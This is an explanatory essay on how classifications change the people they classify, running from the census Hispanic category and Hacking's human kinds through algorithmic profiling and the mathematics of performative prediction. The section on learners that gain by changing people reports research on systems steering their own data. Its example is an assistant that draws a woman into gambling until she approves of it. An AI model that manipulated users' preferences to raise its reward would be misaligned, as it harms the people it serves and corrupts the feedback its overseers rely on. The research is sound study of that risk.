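Activists wanted figures to prove that their communities were poor and needed federal money. They accused the Census Bureau of missing many people in 1970, when it asked only a sample of households about Spanish origin. One of the possible answers was "Central or South American", and some people in the central and southern United States ticked it by mistake. The bureau, which needed the activists' trust, set up an advisory committee that included them.

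Leaders of Mexican American groups also found that they had more influence in Washington if they spoke for a national minority. The Spanish-language television network that later became Univision similarly wanted a national audience to sell to advertisers, so it promoted the 1980 census on air and then used the results in its sales pitch. Mora argues that the category spread partly because its promoters kept it vague. They never had to agree on whether language, ancestry or culture made someone Hispanic.

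The 1980 census included a question about Hispanic origin for every household and counted 14.6 million Hispanics. Many people disliked the word "Hispanic" because it emphasised Spain, and the 1997 federal standard renamed the category "Hispanic or Latino".

Many people of Hispanic ancestry in the United States do not usually describe themselves as Hispanic or Latino. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, 51 per cent of Hispanic adults said they most often described themselves by their family's country of origin, and only 24 per cent used "Hispanic" or "Latino". Pew later found that 11 per cent of American adults with Hispanic ancestry did not consider themselves Hispanic. The proportion rose from 3 per cent among immigrants to about half among people whose families had been in the country for four generations or more.

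Brian Duncan and Stephen Trejo (2011) found that Americans of Mexican descent who no longer report that descent tend to have more education than those who do. Someone who uses the census category to measure how the great-grandchildren of Mexican immigrants are doing will therefore underestimate their success.

### The same person, a different answer

A group can stay the same size while many people enter and leave it. *America's Churning Races* (2017), by Carolyn Liebler and colleagues, linked the answers of 162 million people in the 2000 and 2010 US censuses. About 9.8 million of them, or 6 per cent, were recorded under a different race or Hispanic origin in the second census. Non-Hispanic people recorded in 2000 as white, Black or Asian alone mostly kept the same answer. Changes were much more common among American Indians, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people.

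The number of people who joined a group was often close to the number who left. Suppose a group has 100 members, of whom 40 leave and 45 others join. The published total rises by 5 per cent, but 45 of the 105 members are new. An analyst who compares the group's average income in the two years might mistake the change in membership for a change in individual people's incomes.

People can change their answer without changing how they identify. One person usually fills in the form for the whole household, so a father may have answered in 2000 and his daughter in 2010. People also give inconsistent answers when interviewers repeat the question soon afterwards, especially if they are multiracial. And the people whose records were linked are not representative of the country, because the bureau can match some people's records more easily than others.

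The wording also changed, with a new instruction on the 2010 form that Hispanic origins are not races. According to the Pew Research Center's summary of the linked data, 2.5 million Hispanics moved from "some other race" to white, as one might expect from the instruction, but 1.3 million moved in the opposite direction. The instruction may explain much of the difference between the two flows, but it is unlikely to have caused both.

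Coding had a larger effect on the 2020 jump in the recorded multiracial population. The census form now invited people who ticked "White" or "Black" to write in their origins. The Census Bureau's software read up to 200 characters of each answer, compared with 30 in 2010, and could assign up to six codes instead of two. Someone who ticked "White" and wrote "Mexican" was recorded as being of two races, white and "Some Other Race". Paul Starr and Christina Pao conclude in *The Multiracial Complication* (2024) that the apparent boom came mostly from this procedure.

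The growth in the number of American Indians, from about 520,000 in 1960 to almost 1.9 million in 1990, is a stronger example of changing identity. Births and immigration cannot account for this growth. In *American Indian Ethnic Renewal* (1995), Joane Nagel attributes it largely to people who began to claim an Indian identity, and argues that federal policy and the Red Power protests of the 1960s and 1970s encouraged them. Part of the early growth came from letting people choose their own race, but the number kept rising long after that change.

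### Are people a special kind of target?

Hacking once thought that histories like these distinguished human kinds from *natural kinds*, such as gold or tigers. Members of a natural kind are alike enough that scientists can generalise from some to the rest. If he was right, predictions about people might need a different basis from predictions about gold.

Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, argues against Hacking that classification changes plants and animals as well as people. Because the law bans marijuana, growers hide it in attics and wardrobes, which alters how the plants look. Breeders have reshaped pigs by choosing those that judges named best in show. Hacking answered that people, unlike pigs, know how others classify them. Cooper accepts this difference but doubts its importance, since only bacteria respond to antibiotics and nobody concludes from this that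 bacteria are not a natural kind.

Cooper then considers whether human kinds are merely subjective because ideas affect them. If a woman slims because she thinks she is too fat, her weight really changes. The first Miss World looks plumper in photographs to modern viewers than she did to viewers at the time, but the photographs have not changed. Patients with multiple personality were like the woman who slimmed, since their symptoms really changed. Cooper argues that if human kinds change especially fast, they are less useful for prediction but can still be natural kinds.

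Khalidi's main example is the dog. People picked out the tamer wolves and, over many generations, bred still tamer animals from them. The resulting animals required new categories, from the domestic dog to the golden retriever. The wolves didn't need to know that anyone considered them tame. Hacking had earlier rejected a similar case, the tuberculosis bacterium, arguing that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi responds that a diagnosis, too, changes patients only through what doctors and others do with it.

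Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, raises a different objection. Classifications often change people, but that does not mean anyone has to revise the classification. An HIV diagnosis can transform someone's life without affecting what HIV is or how doctors test for it. Revision is necessary only if many people change in a similar way, and it may just add a subtype. Depression, for example, has a common core around the world, but Tsou cites research in which Chinese patients more often complained of headaches and dizziness, and Western patients more often complained of guilt.

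He also considers schizophrenia a stable biological kind. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2018) retells Hacking's account of how its diagnosis changed. Early psychiatrists thought that hearing voices was a minor symptom, so patients reported it freely. About thirty years later it seemed universal among people with the diagnosis, and psychiatrists made it a main criterion. When schizophrenia became a diagnosis that people wanted to avoid, patients stopped mentioning voices, and psychiatrists gave the symptom less weight. Both views can be correct if the illness stayed the same while patients' reports of it changed. A model trained on the doctors' notes would learn from those reports.

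Laimann thinks the debate has focused too much on instability. When philosophers say that a kind changes, they may mean that its members change or that experts revise their beliefs about it. Predictions can still be good when the members change. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but a cook who knows the air pressure can work out the boiling point. Human kinds are harder to study because they often combine an underlying trait with a social status, and researchers cannot easily tell which produces a pattern. This can mislead them even when nothing changes. If teachers expect little of a group of pupils and teach them less, the pupils' marks may stay low, and a researcher could mistake the effect of the teaching for a lack of ability.

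By 2006 Hacking had given up the distinction between human and natural kinds, because he no longer believed that natural kinds formed a distinct class either. He still saw autism as a moving target. Over sixty years its boundaries had changed, and so had the experience of living with it. Geneticists might one day find an anomaly behind most autism, and that anomaly would be a fixed target, but it would not be the same thing as autism.

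People who train models can usefully distinguish two sorts of label without settling what a natural kind is. Some labels depend on something people cannot easily change by learning about it, such as a virus in the blood, while others depend on what people say and do. Old records are usually a better guide for the first sort. For the second, the analyst needs to know which criteria applied at the time, who asked for the assessment and what depended on the result.

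### What happens when people see their profile

Several researchers have tested whether people come to resemble the way software classifies them. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, showed people fundamentally wrong algorithmic scores of themselves, and their behaviour moved towards the scores. Judging by the results, the score may have served as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjusted too little, or given them an excuse to behave selfishly. Part of the effect appeared only when the scores came from an algorithm rather than human experts.

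Advertisements can act as labels too. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes experiments by researchers at Ohio State University in which people saw adverts that they believed companies had chosen for them. Those who thought the choice was based on their past behaviour took the advert as a description of themselves, for instance as sophisticated or environmentally conscious. They then became more likely to act that way in general, not only to buy the product. Adverts chosen by age or sex did not have this effect.

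This fits a broader pattern that *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) reports in its review of earlier studies. How strongly an algorithm's output affects people's view of themselves depends on whether they think it reflects their own personality and interests or something external, such as a software update. The evidence that unflattering profiles have an effect is weaker. *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, an experiment with 120 people, found only some support for the idea that unfavourable adverts temporarily change how people see themselves.

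People can take on a category even when no algorithm is involved. The New Republic mentions a 2002 Japanese study in which people took bogus personality tests. Those told they had a trait, such as extroversion, tended to believe it and then act accordingly.

These experiments measure the first half of a loop, in which a classification changes a person. None of them tracked whether anyone then revised the classification. The changes they measured were also brief and took place in a laboratory, while autistic adults built their movement over decades.

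Claims about complete loops are mostly conjecture so far. Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, applies Hacking's theory to AI companions and virtual therapists. The Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* predicts that people who delegate tasks to AI agents may become new kinds of people, such as the "agent-reliant" and the "agent-skeptic". *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes a possible loop in which people learn that others consider their way of using AI abnormal, so they hide it or give it up. The lack of visible use then seems to confirm that nobody needed it. This could happen, and it would leave a gap in the data, but the paper argues for the mechanism without measuring it.

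### Categories that nobody announces

People cannot adopt or reject a category until they learn that it exists. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 74 per cent of American Facebook users did not know that the company kept a list of their interests and traits. When Pew directed respondents to the page showing it, 59 per cent said the list described them accurately, 27 per cent said it did not, and 11 per cent had no list.

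Hidden categories can still affect people through how others treat them, which the Cosmos Institute calls covert classification. If everyone treats a man as an expert, he may start to behave like one even if nobody has told him they think he is one. A film service that classes someone as a fan of costume dramas can change what she watches by changing what it offers her. If she then watches more of them, her viewing becomes new evidence for the classification. This feedback loop occurs without her coming to see herself as a member of the category.

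Organised resistance is harder when people do not know what they have in common. The Namasudras could petition the census because its tables had a name for them, and autistic adults could find one another through their diagnosis. Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling isolates people because each sees only what the system shows them, which makes it hard to compare experiences or develop words for a harm that many of them share. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not estimate how many people this affects.

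People may also lack legal protection when an algorithm sorts them into a new kind of group. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, points out that discrimination law protects groups such as those based on sex or ethnicity, but algorithms can sort people into groups that the law does not cover. A model might, for example, give worse terms to people who fill in forms late at night. These people have no name for themselves and no association, and they probably don't know that the time matters.

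A person who doesn't know how a model classified her may still change how she sees herself. If three lenders refuse her a loan, she may decide that she is bad with money and stop applying. She inferred this category from the refusals, and it may have little to do with the model's reason for turning her down. The lenders' later records will contain fewer applications from people like her, but no explanation of why they stopped applying.

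## The mathematics of retraining on a population that responds

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because a forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so become wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the mathematics, begins with his argument and uses *performativity* to mean the causal influence of a prediction on what it predicts.

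In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, showed that a published forecast can be correct even when people respond to it. Suppose a candidate would win 56 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe. Each point of the forecast above 50 lowers her share by a fifth of a point. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 56, the candidate will get only 54.8, but a forecast of 55 will be correct.

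Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if R has no jumps, at least one forecast must come true.

The argument proves that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't give the pollster a way to find it. It also concerns a single number for a whole electorate or economy, whereas a predictive model makes a separate prediction for each person and may be too simple to be right about everyone. People may also change their features, not just their outcomes.

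### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to machine learning. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a regression. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data, both features and outcomes, that result from deploying the model θ. A model's *performative risk* is its average penalty on the data that it produces itself:

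PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary machine learning evaluates every candidate model on the same data distribution. Here, deploying a model changes the distribution, so there are two ways to define a good model. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model better fits the data that results from deploying it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

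A small example shows the difference. An office makes one prediction θ, between 0 and 1, of the chance that any person will have some outcome. The rate of the outcome would be a if the office predicted 0, and the prediction raises it to a + 0.5θ. The penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction for any set of records is the rate in those records. Each time the office retrains, it sets θ to the last rate it observed. With a = 0.2 and a first prediction of 0:

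| Round | Prediction in use | Resulting rate | Distance of prediction from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3875 | 0.025 |

The predictions tend to 0.4, which is stable because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But it is not optimal. If the rate is p, the average squared error is p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ², or p − 2pθ + θ². Putting in p = a + 0.5θ makes the squares cancel:

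PR(θ) = a + θ(0.5 − 2a)

When a = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.1θ. The error is 0.24 at the stable prediction, but only 0.20 if the office predicts 0 for everyone. Predicting 0 is too low, since 20 per cent of people still have the outcome, but it keeps the outcome rate down, and rarer outcomes are easier to predict.

When a = 0.3, the optimum moves to the other end. The stable prediction is now 0.6, again with an error of 0.24. The performative risk is 0.3 − 0.1θ, which is lowest at θ = 1, where the office drives the rate to 0.8 and has an error of 0.20. The formula does not depend on whether the outcome is good. The optimal model helps people if the outcome is graduation, but if it is long-term unemployment, the model predicts that everyone will stay unemployed and raises the share who do from 60 to 80 per cent.

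An office can check whether its model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. To check whether the model is optimal, the office would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because a stable model always fits the data collected under it, even when deploying a different model would work better.

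### Why retraining can settle down

The central theorem of the 2020 paper gives conditions under which retraining reaches a stable model. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between datasets is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the points of one dataset to turn it into the other. In the office example, raising θ by 0.1 changes the outcome for 5 per cent of people, so ε is 0.5.
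- γ measures how sharply the penalty curves upwards as a model moves away from the best one. For the squared error (y − θ)² it is 2.
- β limits how much the slope of the penalty changes when a data point or the model moves by one unit. In the example it is also 2.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the example this factor is 0.5 × 2 / 2 = 0.5, so the values in the last column of the table halve each round.

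The proof compares what happens to two different starting models:

1. Deploy two models that are a distance d apart. Their data are at most εd apart.
2. At any given model, the slope of the average penalty therefore differs by at most βεd between the two datasets.
3. Retrain on each dataset. The best model for the first dataset has a slope of zero there, so its slope on the second dataset is at most βεd. But a model at a distance r from the best one for the second dataset has a slope of at least γr. So γr ≤ βεd, or r ≤ (εβ/γ)d.
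4. Retraining has brought the two models closer together by the factor εβ/γ. If one of them is the stable model, it stays where it is and the other moves towards it.

The theorem describes convergence in rounds of retraining, and a round can be long. In the example, the office needs six rounds to get within 0.01 of the stable prediction. A website might retrain six times in a week. With about five years between a forecast and its effect on a new model, as in Wisconsin's dropout warnings, six rounds would take about three decades.

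Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the rate were 1 − θ, so that people did the opposite of what the office predicted. The sensitivity would then be 1, equal to γ/β rather than below it. Retraining from 0 would give predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, although a prediction of 0.5 would be stable.

A further theorem limits the distance between a stable model and an optimal one to 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the penalty can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the office example, L is 1, so the limit is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. If people responded a tenth as strongly, the limit would be 0.05. An office whose predictions have little influence can therefore retrain in the ordinary way and end up close to the optimum.

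Finding the optimum itself is harder, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that methods for finding it need much stricter assumptions. The office example shows one reason. If the response were stronger than 0.5 but weaker than 1, retraining would still converge, but a graph of the performative risk would be shaped like a hill. The lowest error would be at one of the two ends, and an office that improved its prediction in small steps could end up at the wrong one.

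### Cut-offs and cycles

Many offices act on a prediction only when it exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change in the model can produce a large change in the data. This is why no single forecast was stable at the hospital that sent nurses only to patients with a forecast above 30 per cent. Its readmission rate kept alternating between 20 per cent with visits and 40 per cent without.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a recent proof that finding a single stable model is hard when εβ/γ is above 1, even without jumps. The problem belongs to a class for which computer scientists know no efficient general method. Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the office use a mixture of models.

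Farina and Perdomo's result relies on *regret*, the total penalty of the models an office has used minus the total penalty of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. An algorithm has *no regret* if Regret(T)/T tends to zero, where Regret(T) is its regret after T rounds. They prove that if an office picks at random among the models that such an algorithm produced, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T, however people respond. This holds because regret and stability both involve comparing the models with a fixed alternative on the data that those models produced.

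Training on the hospital's records from every year, instead of only the latest, is such an algorithm. The forecasts are 40, 30, 33, 30, 32, 30, 31 and so on, settling at 30 per cent. Nurses visit every other year, so the readmission rate alternates between 20 and 40 per cent. The average is 30, and no other single forecast would fit the records better, so the hospital has reached stability by the definition. But in an average year, 10 more patients in every 100 are readmitted than if the nurses always visited.

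### When people respond strongly

The 2020 theorem covers weak responses, and Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that in real settings the model's influence is often large. He assumes that the average outcome has two parts, a *stable signal* s that does not depend on the model, and feedback of strength b:

average outcome = s + b × prediction

The office example has this form, with s = a and b = 0.5. Hardt's example is a video site that gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time. Suppose a video would get 10 minutes of watch time on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5 minutes. If the first prediction is 0, repeated retraining gives predictions of 10, 25 and 47.5 minutes, and they continue to grow without limit.

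Hardt's remedy is *regularisation*, a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which pulls predictions towards zero. Each new prediction is then (s + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ). With δ = 1, the predictions are 5, 8.75, 11.6 and so on, approaching 20 minutes. A better video with a signal of 12 minutes would approach 24, so the ranking follows quality even though feedback accounts for most of the watch time. However, the predicted times are wrong, because people watch for 40 minutes when the prediction is 20.

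In this setting an office can also skip most of the retraining. In the first table, the prediction moved by 0.2 and then by 0.1. The second step is half the first, so b is 0.5 and the stable prediction is 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Two rounds are enough to calculate this, as long as the response is linear and does not change in the meantime. If a recession begins between the rounds, the size of the second step reflects the recession as well as the feedback.

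The result is less reassuring for administrative records than for videos. If feedback is stronger for some cases than for others, the ranking can be wrong. With δ = 1, two police districts with the same signal of 10 would end at 20 and 10 if b were 1.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The stable signal is only the part of the record that does not depend on the model. If an office has always overlooked fraud by well-dressed claimants, retraining will converge towards a signal that includes that habit.

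### Learning and steering

Let φ be the model in use now and θ a possible replacement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of θ into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The part before the bracket is the new model's error on present data, and reducing it is *learning* in the usual sense. The bracket is the change in error that comes from changing the data. Making it negative is *steering*, which means reducing error by changing the population instead of describing it better.

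The office with a = 0.3 has an error of 0.24 at its stable prediction of 0.6. If it switches to a prediction of 1, the error on present data rises to 0.40, because 40 per cent of people do not have the outcome. But the switch also raises the outcome rate to 0.8, which reduces the error to 0.20. The office therefore ends up with a lower error than it had at the stable prediction, even though a prediction of 1 fit the original population worse.

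A model that distinguishes between groups can steer outcomes by exaggerating the groups' differences. Perdomo and colleagues give a formula for two equally large groups, illustrated here with invented numbers. The groups have rates of 60 and 40 per cent when every prediction is 50 per cent. Each group's rate moves by a fifth of the distance between its prediction and 50.

| | Prediction | Actual rate | Average squared error |
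|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 62.5% and 37.5% | 62.5% and 37.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal model | 66.7% and 33.3% | 63.3% and 36.7% | 0.2333 |

The optimal model overstates the gap because predicting a wide gap helps create one, and groups that differ more are easier to predict. The gain in accuracy is tiny, but an office that looked only at its error rate would still prefer this model.

Sometimes a prediction is meant to change the outcome, as when a school issues dropout warnings in the hope that they will prove wrong. Fybish and Susnjak describe a debate between an appraisal view, which holds that performativity can be good, and a mitigation view, which holds that it should be counteracted. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because the first may let values shape models in ways that damage their credibility and the second may give up real benefits. Squared error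 contains no preference about outcomes, but one can be added to the penalty.

### How much an organisation can steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far an organisation can change the people it deals with. For each action f that it could take, such as deploying a new model, they compare a person's present data z(u) with the data z_f(u) that would follow. *Performative power* is the average change under the action that changes people most:

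P = largest value, over all actions f, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

They prove that an organisation that simply trains on past data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum. If its predictions could change the outcome for at most one person in a hundred, and L is 1 as before, it could gain at most 0.04 by steering. The limit is of little use for powerful organisations. The office with a = 0.2 can raise the rate from 0.4 to as much as 0.7, so P is at least 0.3 and the limit is at least 1.2, although squared error here never exceeds 1. The office's actual gain from steering is 0.04.

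P refers to the most effective action, so the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on P. On a website, researchers can swap the first and second items in a list in an experiment and count how many people change what they click on. Indonesia's television question lowered reported ownership by 1.7 percentage points, a small effect that similarly measures the government's power over one entry in its files.

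Hardt and colleagues then ask what gives a firm this power. In their model, people change their features to get a favourable decision, but they will not put more into this than the service is worth to them compared with the alternatives. A firm therefore has more power if its service is valuable and people have no good alternative, and it has the most power if it can also tailor its decisions to each person. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power falls to zero in equilibrium.

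Competition also affects which kind of model firms end up with. If many firms share a population equally and each optimises for itself, they approach a stable point, because no firm can move the population alone. If they collude, they can steer the population together and choose the same optimal point as a monopoly. This analysis assumes that people know the rules and respond rationally, which is often untrue of welfare claimants. Still, a welfare office resembles a monopoly in that its claimants cannot go elsewhere.

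### Learners that gain by changing people

An organisation may steer the population it classifies without anyone planning it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learning algorithms that change their own data, and distinguishes three conditions for an incentive. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance, given enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does so.

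In the office with a = 0.3, there is always an incentive to raise the rate, because predicting 1 instead of 0.6 reduces the error from 0.24 to 0.20. Ordinary retraining doesn't detect this, because the software takes last year's records as given and keeps predicting 0.6, which fits them best. But suppose the office tests a prediction of 0.6 in one town and 1 in another, waits for the outcomes, and adopts whichever had the lower error. The results will then show the lower error at 1, and the office will choose the model that makes the outcome more common. Hardt and colleagues list such randomised comparisons, which many organisations regard as good practice, among the ways a firm can optimise for the data it will produce.

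It is hard to tell from a learner's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive by chance or for lack of data or capacity. *Hidden Incentives* therefore proposes "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will pursue any incentive revealed to it. These tests can show that a training method is capable of finding strategies for pursuing such incentives, but they do not measure how often systems in use steer people.

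The worry is greater when success is measured by a person's approval, since a system may be able to change what she approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) modifies the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and receives a reward after each step. The usual version has one fixed reward function. The paper uses a separate reward function for each state of a person's preferences, and lets the AI's actions affect which one she has. The same event can then be good under one function and bad under another.

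Suppose a woman wants to gamble less, but an assistant draws her into gambling until she is glad she gambles. The assistant did harm by her original preferences but did well by her later ones. If developers train it on how satisfied she is at the end, they reward it for changing her preferences. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems do what people want, may systematically encourage such questionable influence. Developers could instead score the assistant by her original preferences, but that would also penalize it for any change of mind she was right to make.

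### Calibrated predictions that explain nothing

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always make calibrated predictions, meaning predictions that match the outcome rates observed after people respond to them. Morgenstern had doubted that a public forecast could be right. The predictions can be calibrated within many groups at once, even if people's responses change abruptly when a prediction changes slightly. The proof requires that outcomes stay within a fixed range, that predictions affect outcomes but not features, and that the forecaster may choose predictions partly at random.

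One method that achieves this uses past errors to choose each new prediction. For every possible prediction, it adds up the earlier errors (outcome minus prediction), giving more weight to similar people with similar predictions. If the sum is positive at a prediction of 1, earlier predictions were too low, and it predicts 1. If the sum is negative at 0, it predicts 0. Otherwise it looks for a prediction at which the sum is zero. After n cases, the finished forecaster uses one of the n earlier rules, picked at random, for each new person. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

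Perdomo then shows how little this guarantees. Suppose the outcome occurs at a rate of p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher, so that forecasts nearly fulfil themselves. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 per cent and slightly more gets rates of about 51 and 49 per cent, which average to about 50. These forecasts are performatively stable and almost perfectly calibrated. But everyone gets practically the same forecast and half of them have the outcome, so the forecasts explain none of the differences between people, and the squared error is 0.25.

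A forecaster who always predicted 0 would produce a rate of 1 per cent and an error of 0.01. The calibrated forecaster has the highest possible performative risk in this example. The example is artificial, because few real populations follow forecasts so closely, but it shows that calibration does not prove a model is good once predictions influence outcomes.

### Learning from people who have already responded

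Most of these theorems assume that an agency has data on the whole population. In practice, an agency might test a model in one region, retrain it on people who have responded to it, and then use it across the country. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, work out how far a model's error in the wider population can exceed its error in the sample.

The paper's guarantee weakens as m/n grows, where n is the sample size and m is the number of people in the sample who respond. A bigger sample reduces the ordinary sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the rest of the error if the same share of people respond. The paper describes this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

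Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bound with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3 per cent, had at least one changed feature 14 days later. Treating these changes as responses to a model, they calculate with 95 per cent confidence that the error in the original population is at most 0.30 above the error in the retraining data. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this and the responses for 0.29. They use logistic loss, on which a forecast of 50 per cent for everyone scores 0.69, so a margin of 0.30 is very wide. This figure is a worst case, and the true gap may be much smaller. The records contain no historical predictions, and the researchers present the exercise only as an illustration.

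A second simulation modelled an agency that sends the people at highest risk to training courses, and assumed that everyone who attends finds work. As the share sent on courses rose from 1 to 50 per cent, the guarantee for the agency's next model became weaker.

In the worst case, people in the sample fulfil the predictions and everyone else does the opposite. A model repeatedly retrained on the sample then appears to improve while becoming less suited to the country. Rodemann and colleagues find that the original model, trained before anyone had responded, has the strongest guarantee. The later samples are still useful for estimating how many people will respond. In the simulated hospital, the model that was never updated also did better when there was feedback. Neither result shows that an old model will still work after outside changes, such as a new treatment or a recession.

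### Memory, and labels that change their meaning

The distribution map depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the population as reacting to each model as if it were the first. But someone who has stopped applying for loans after three refusals may stay away even if the bank returns to the model it used before the refusals.

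Several researchers have dropped this assumption. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) credits Gavin Brown and colleagues (2022) with the version in which the response depends on the population's current state as well as the model. The new data are then Tr(d, θ) instead of D(θ), where d is the previous data. Rodemann and colleagues use this version, and Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to data that depend on every model deployed so far.

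Memory can slow retraining without changing the rate it converges to. Suppose that in the office example with a = 0.2, only half of the response happens each year. The new rate is then the average of last year's rate and 0.2 + 0.5θ. Starting from a rate of 0.2, the office observes 0.25, 0.2875, 0.316 and so on. The rate still tends to 0.4, but its distance from 0.4 shrinks by a quarter each year instead of by half.

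The population's response can also change over time. Hardt shows that if feedback stays weak enough relative to the regularisation, the first model's influence gradually disappears with retraining, even if conditions never settle. Retraining may then never reach a stable point, and the predictions keep following the changes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that performativity is a permanent condition of applied machine learning, and calls for continuous engagement by institutions instead of a search for equilibrium. Hardt's result partly meets this objection because it doesn't require an equilibrium, but it doesn't specify what the institutions should do.

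The assumption that the set of outcomes is fixed is harder to drop. The distribution map allows the share of people labeled "autistic" to rise or fall, but it requires the label's meaning to stay the same. In a looping effect, the meaning changes too. An analyst could enter a broader definition as a rise in the rate, and the arithmetic would still work, but comparing models would no longer make sense.

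Suppose 10 per cent of people meet the definition of a disability, and a model predicts that rate for everyone. Its squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Another model identifies so many claimants that officials narrow the definition until only 1 per cent qualify. Predicting 1 per cent for everyone then gives an error of about 0.01. The second model has a much lower performative risk, even though nobody's health has changed and the two errors are measured against different definitions.

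Some of the newer work partly relaxes this assumption. Hardt's stable signal can vary from round to round, so it can represent a drifting definition as long as the drift comes from outside. The work on influenceable rewards goes further by letting the system's own actions change the standard for judging an outcome, but that standard belongs to the person the system affects. An administrative category also depends on the officials who define it, so a model of a full looping effect would have to include how they respond to the people they classify.

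## Ways to correct labels, categories and loops

Most remedies correct errors at one step between a category and the records it produces, and leave errors at the other steps. For example, a random audit can uncover fraud that earlier investigators missed, but if the office counts forgetting to report a flatmate as fraud, the auditors will too. An office with several problems therefore needs several remedies, and some of them conflict.

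### Better labels

The most direct remedy is to measure what one wants to know. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict flare-ups of chronic illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores nearly doubled. Their hospital already had the diagnoses. An office without such data has to collect them, but it can start with a sample to find out how far its proxy is wrong and for whom.

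If past decisions changed the outcomes, an analyst can predict what would happen without help by learning from people who received none. Zhang and Coston make clear that this works only if the records contain what officials knew when they decided. Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of caseworkers who learn things from homeless people in conversation and never log them. A standard model then underestimates the risk for people whom caseworkers prioritized for unrecorded reasons.

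Their method sets a limit, Γ, on how much unrecorded information could have changed the odds that someone got no help. In the invented child-welfare example, workers screened out 20 of 100 families, and 10 of the 20 were the subject of a new report. Each of the 20 stood for 5 families, so the estimated risk of a new report was 50 per cent. If Γ is 2, the true odds of being screened out could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, so one family could stand for anything from 3 to 9. The 20 families must still stand for 100 in total. The risk is 70 per cent if the 10 families with a new report stand for 7 each and the others for 3 each, and 30 per cent if those numbers are swapped.

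Edmonds and colleagues look for the score that performs best when the weights are as unfavourable as these limits allow. On partly simulated data, this reduced calibration error by up to 28.9 per cent compared with traditional methods and up to 9.8 per cent compared with the best recent one. But someone has to choose Γ, and they can't tell from the records how much the caseworkers knew.

### Random audits

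An office that investigates only people with high scores learns nothing about everyone else. It can fix this by also investigating people drawn at random. Take two groups that both have a true fraud rate of 10 per cent, but whose records show 4 and 1 per cent because the office investigated one group more. If the office now draws 400 people at random from each, it should find about 40 cases in both, whatever it did before. For large groups, the 95 per cent margin of error on a rate p from a sample of n people is

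margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| People sampled per group | Expected cases | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% ± 5.9 points |
| 400 | 40 | 10% ± 2.9 points |
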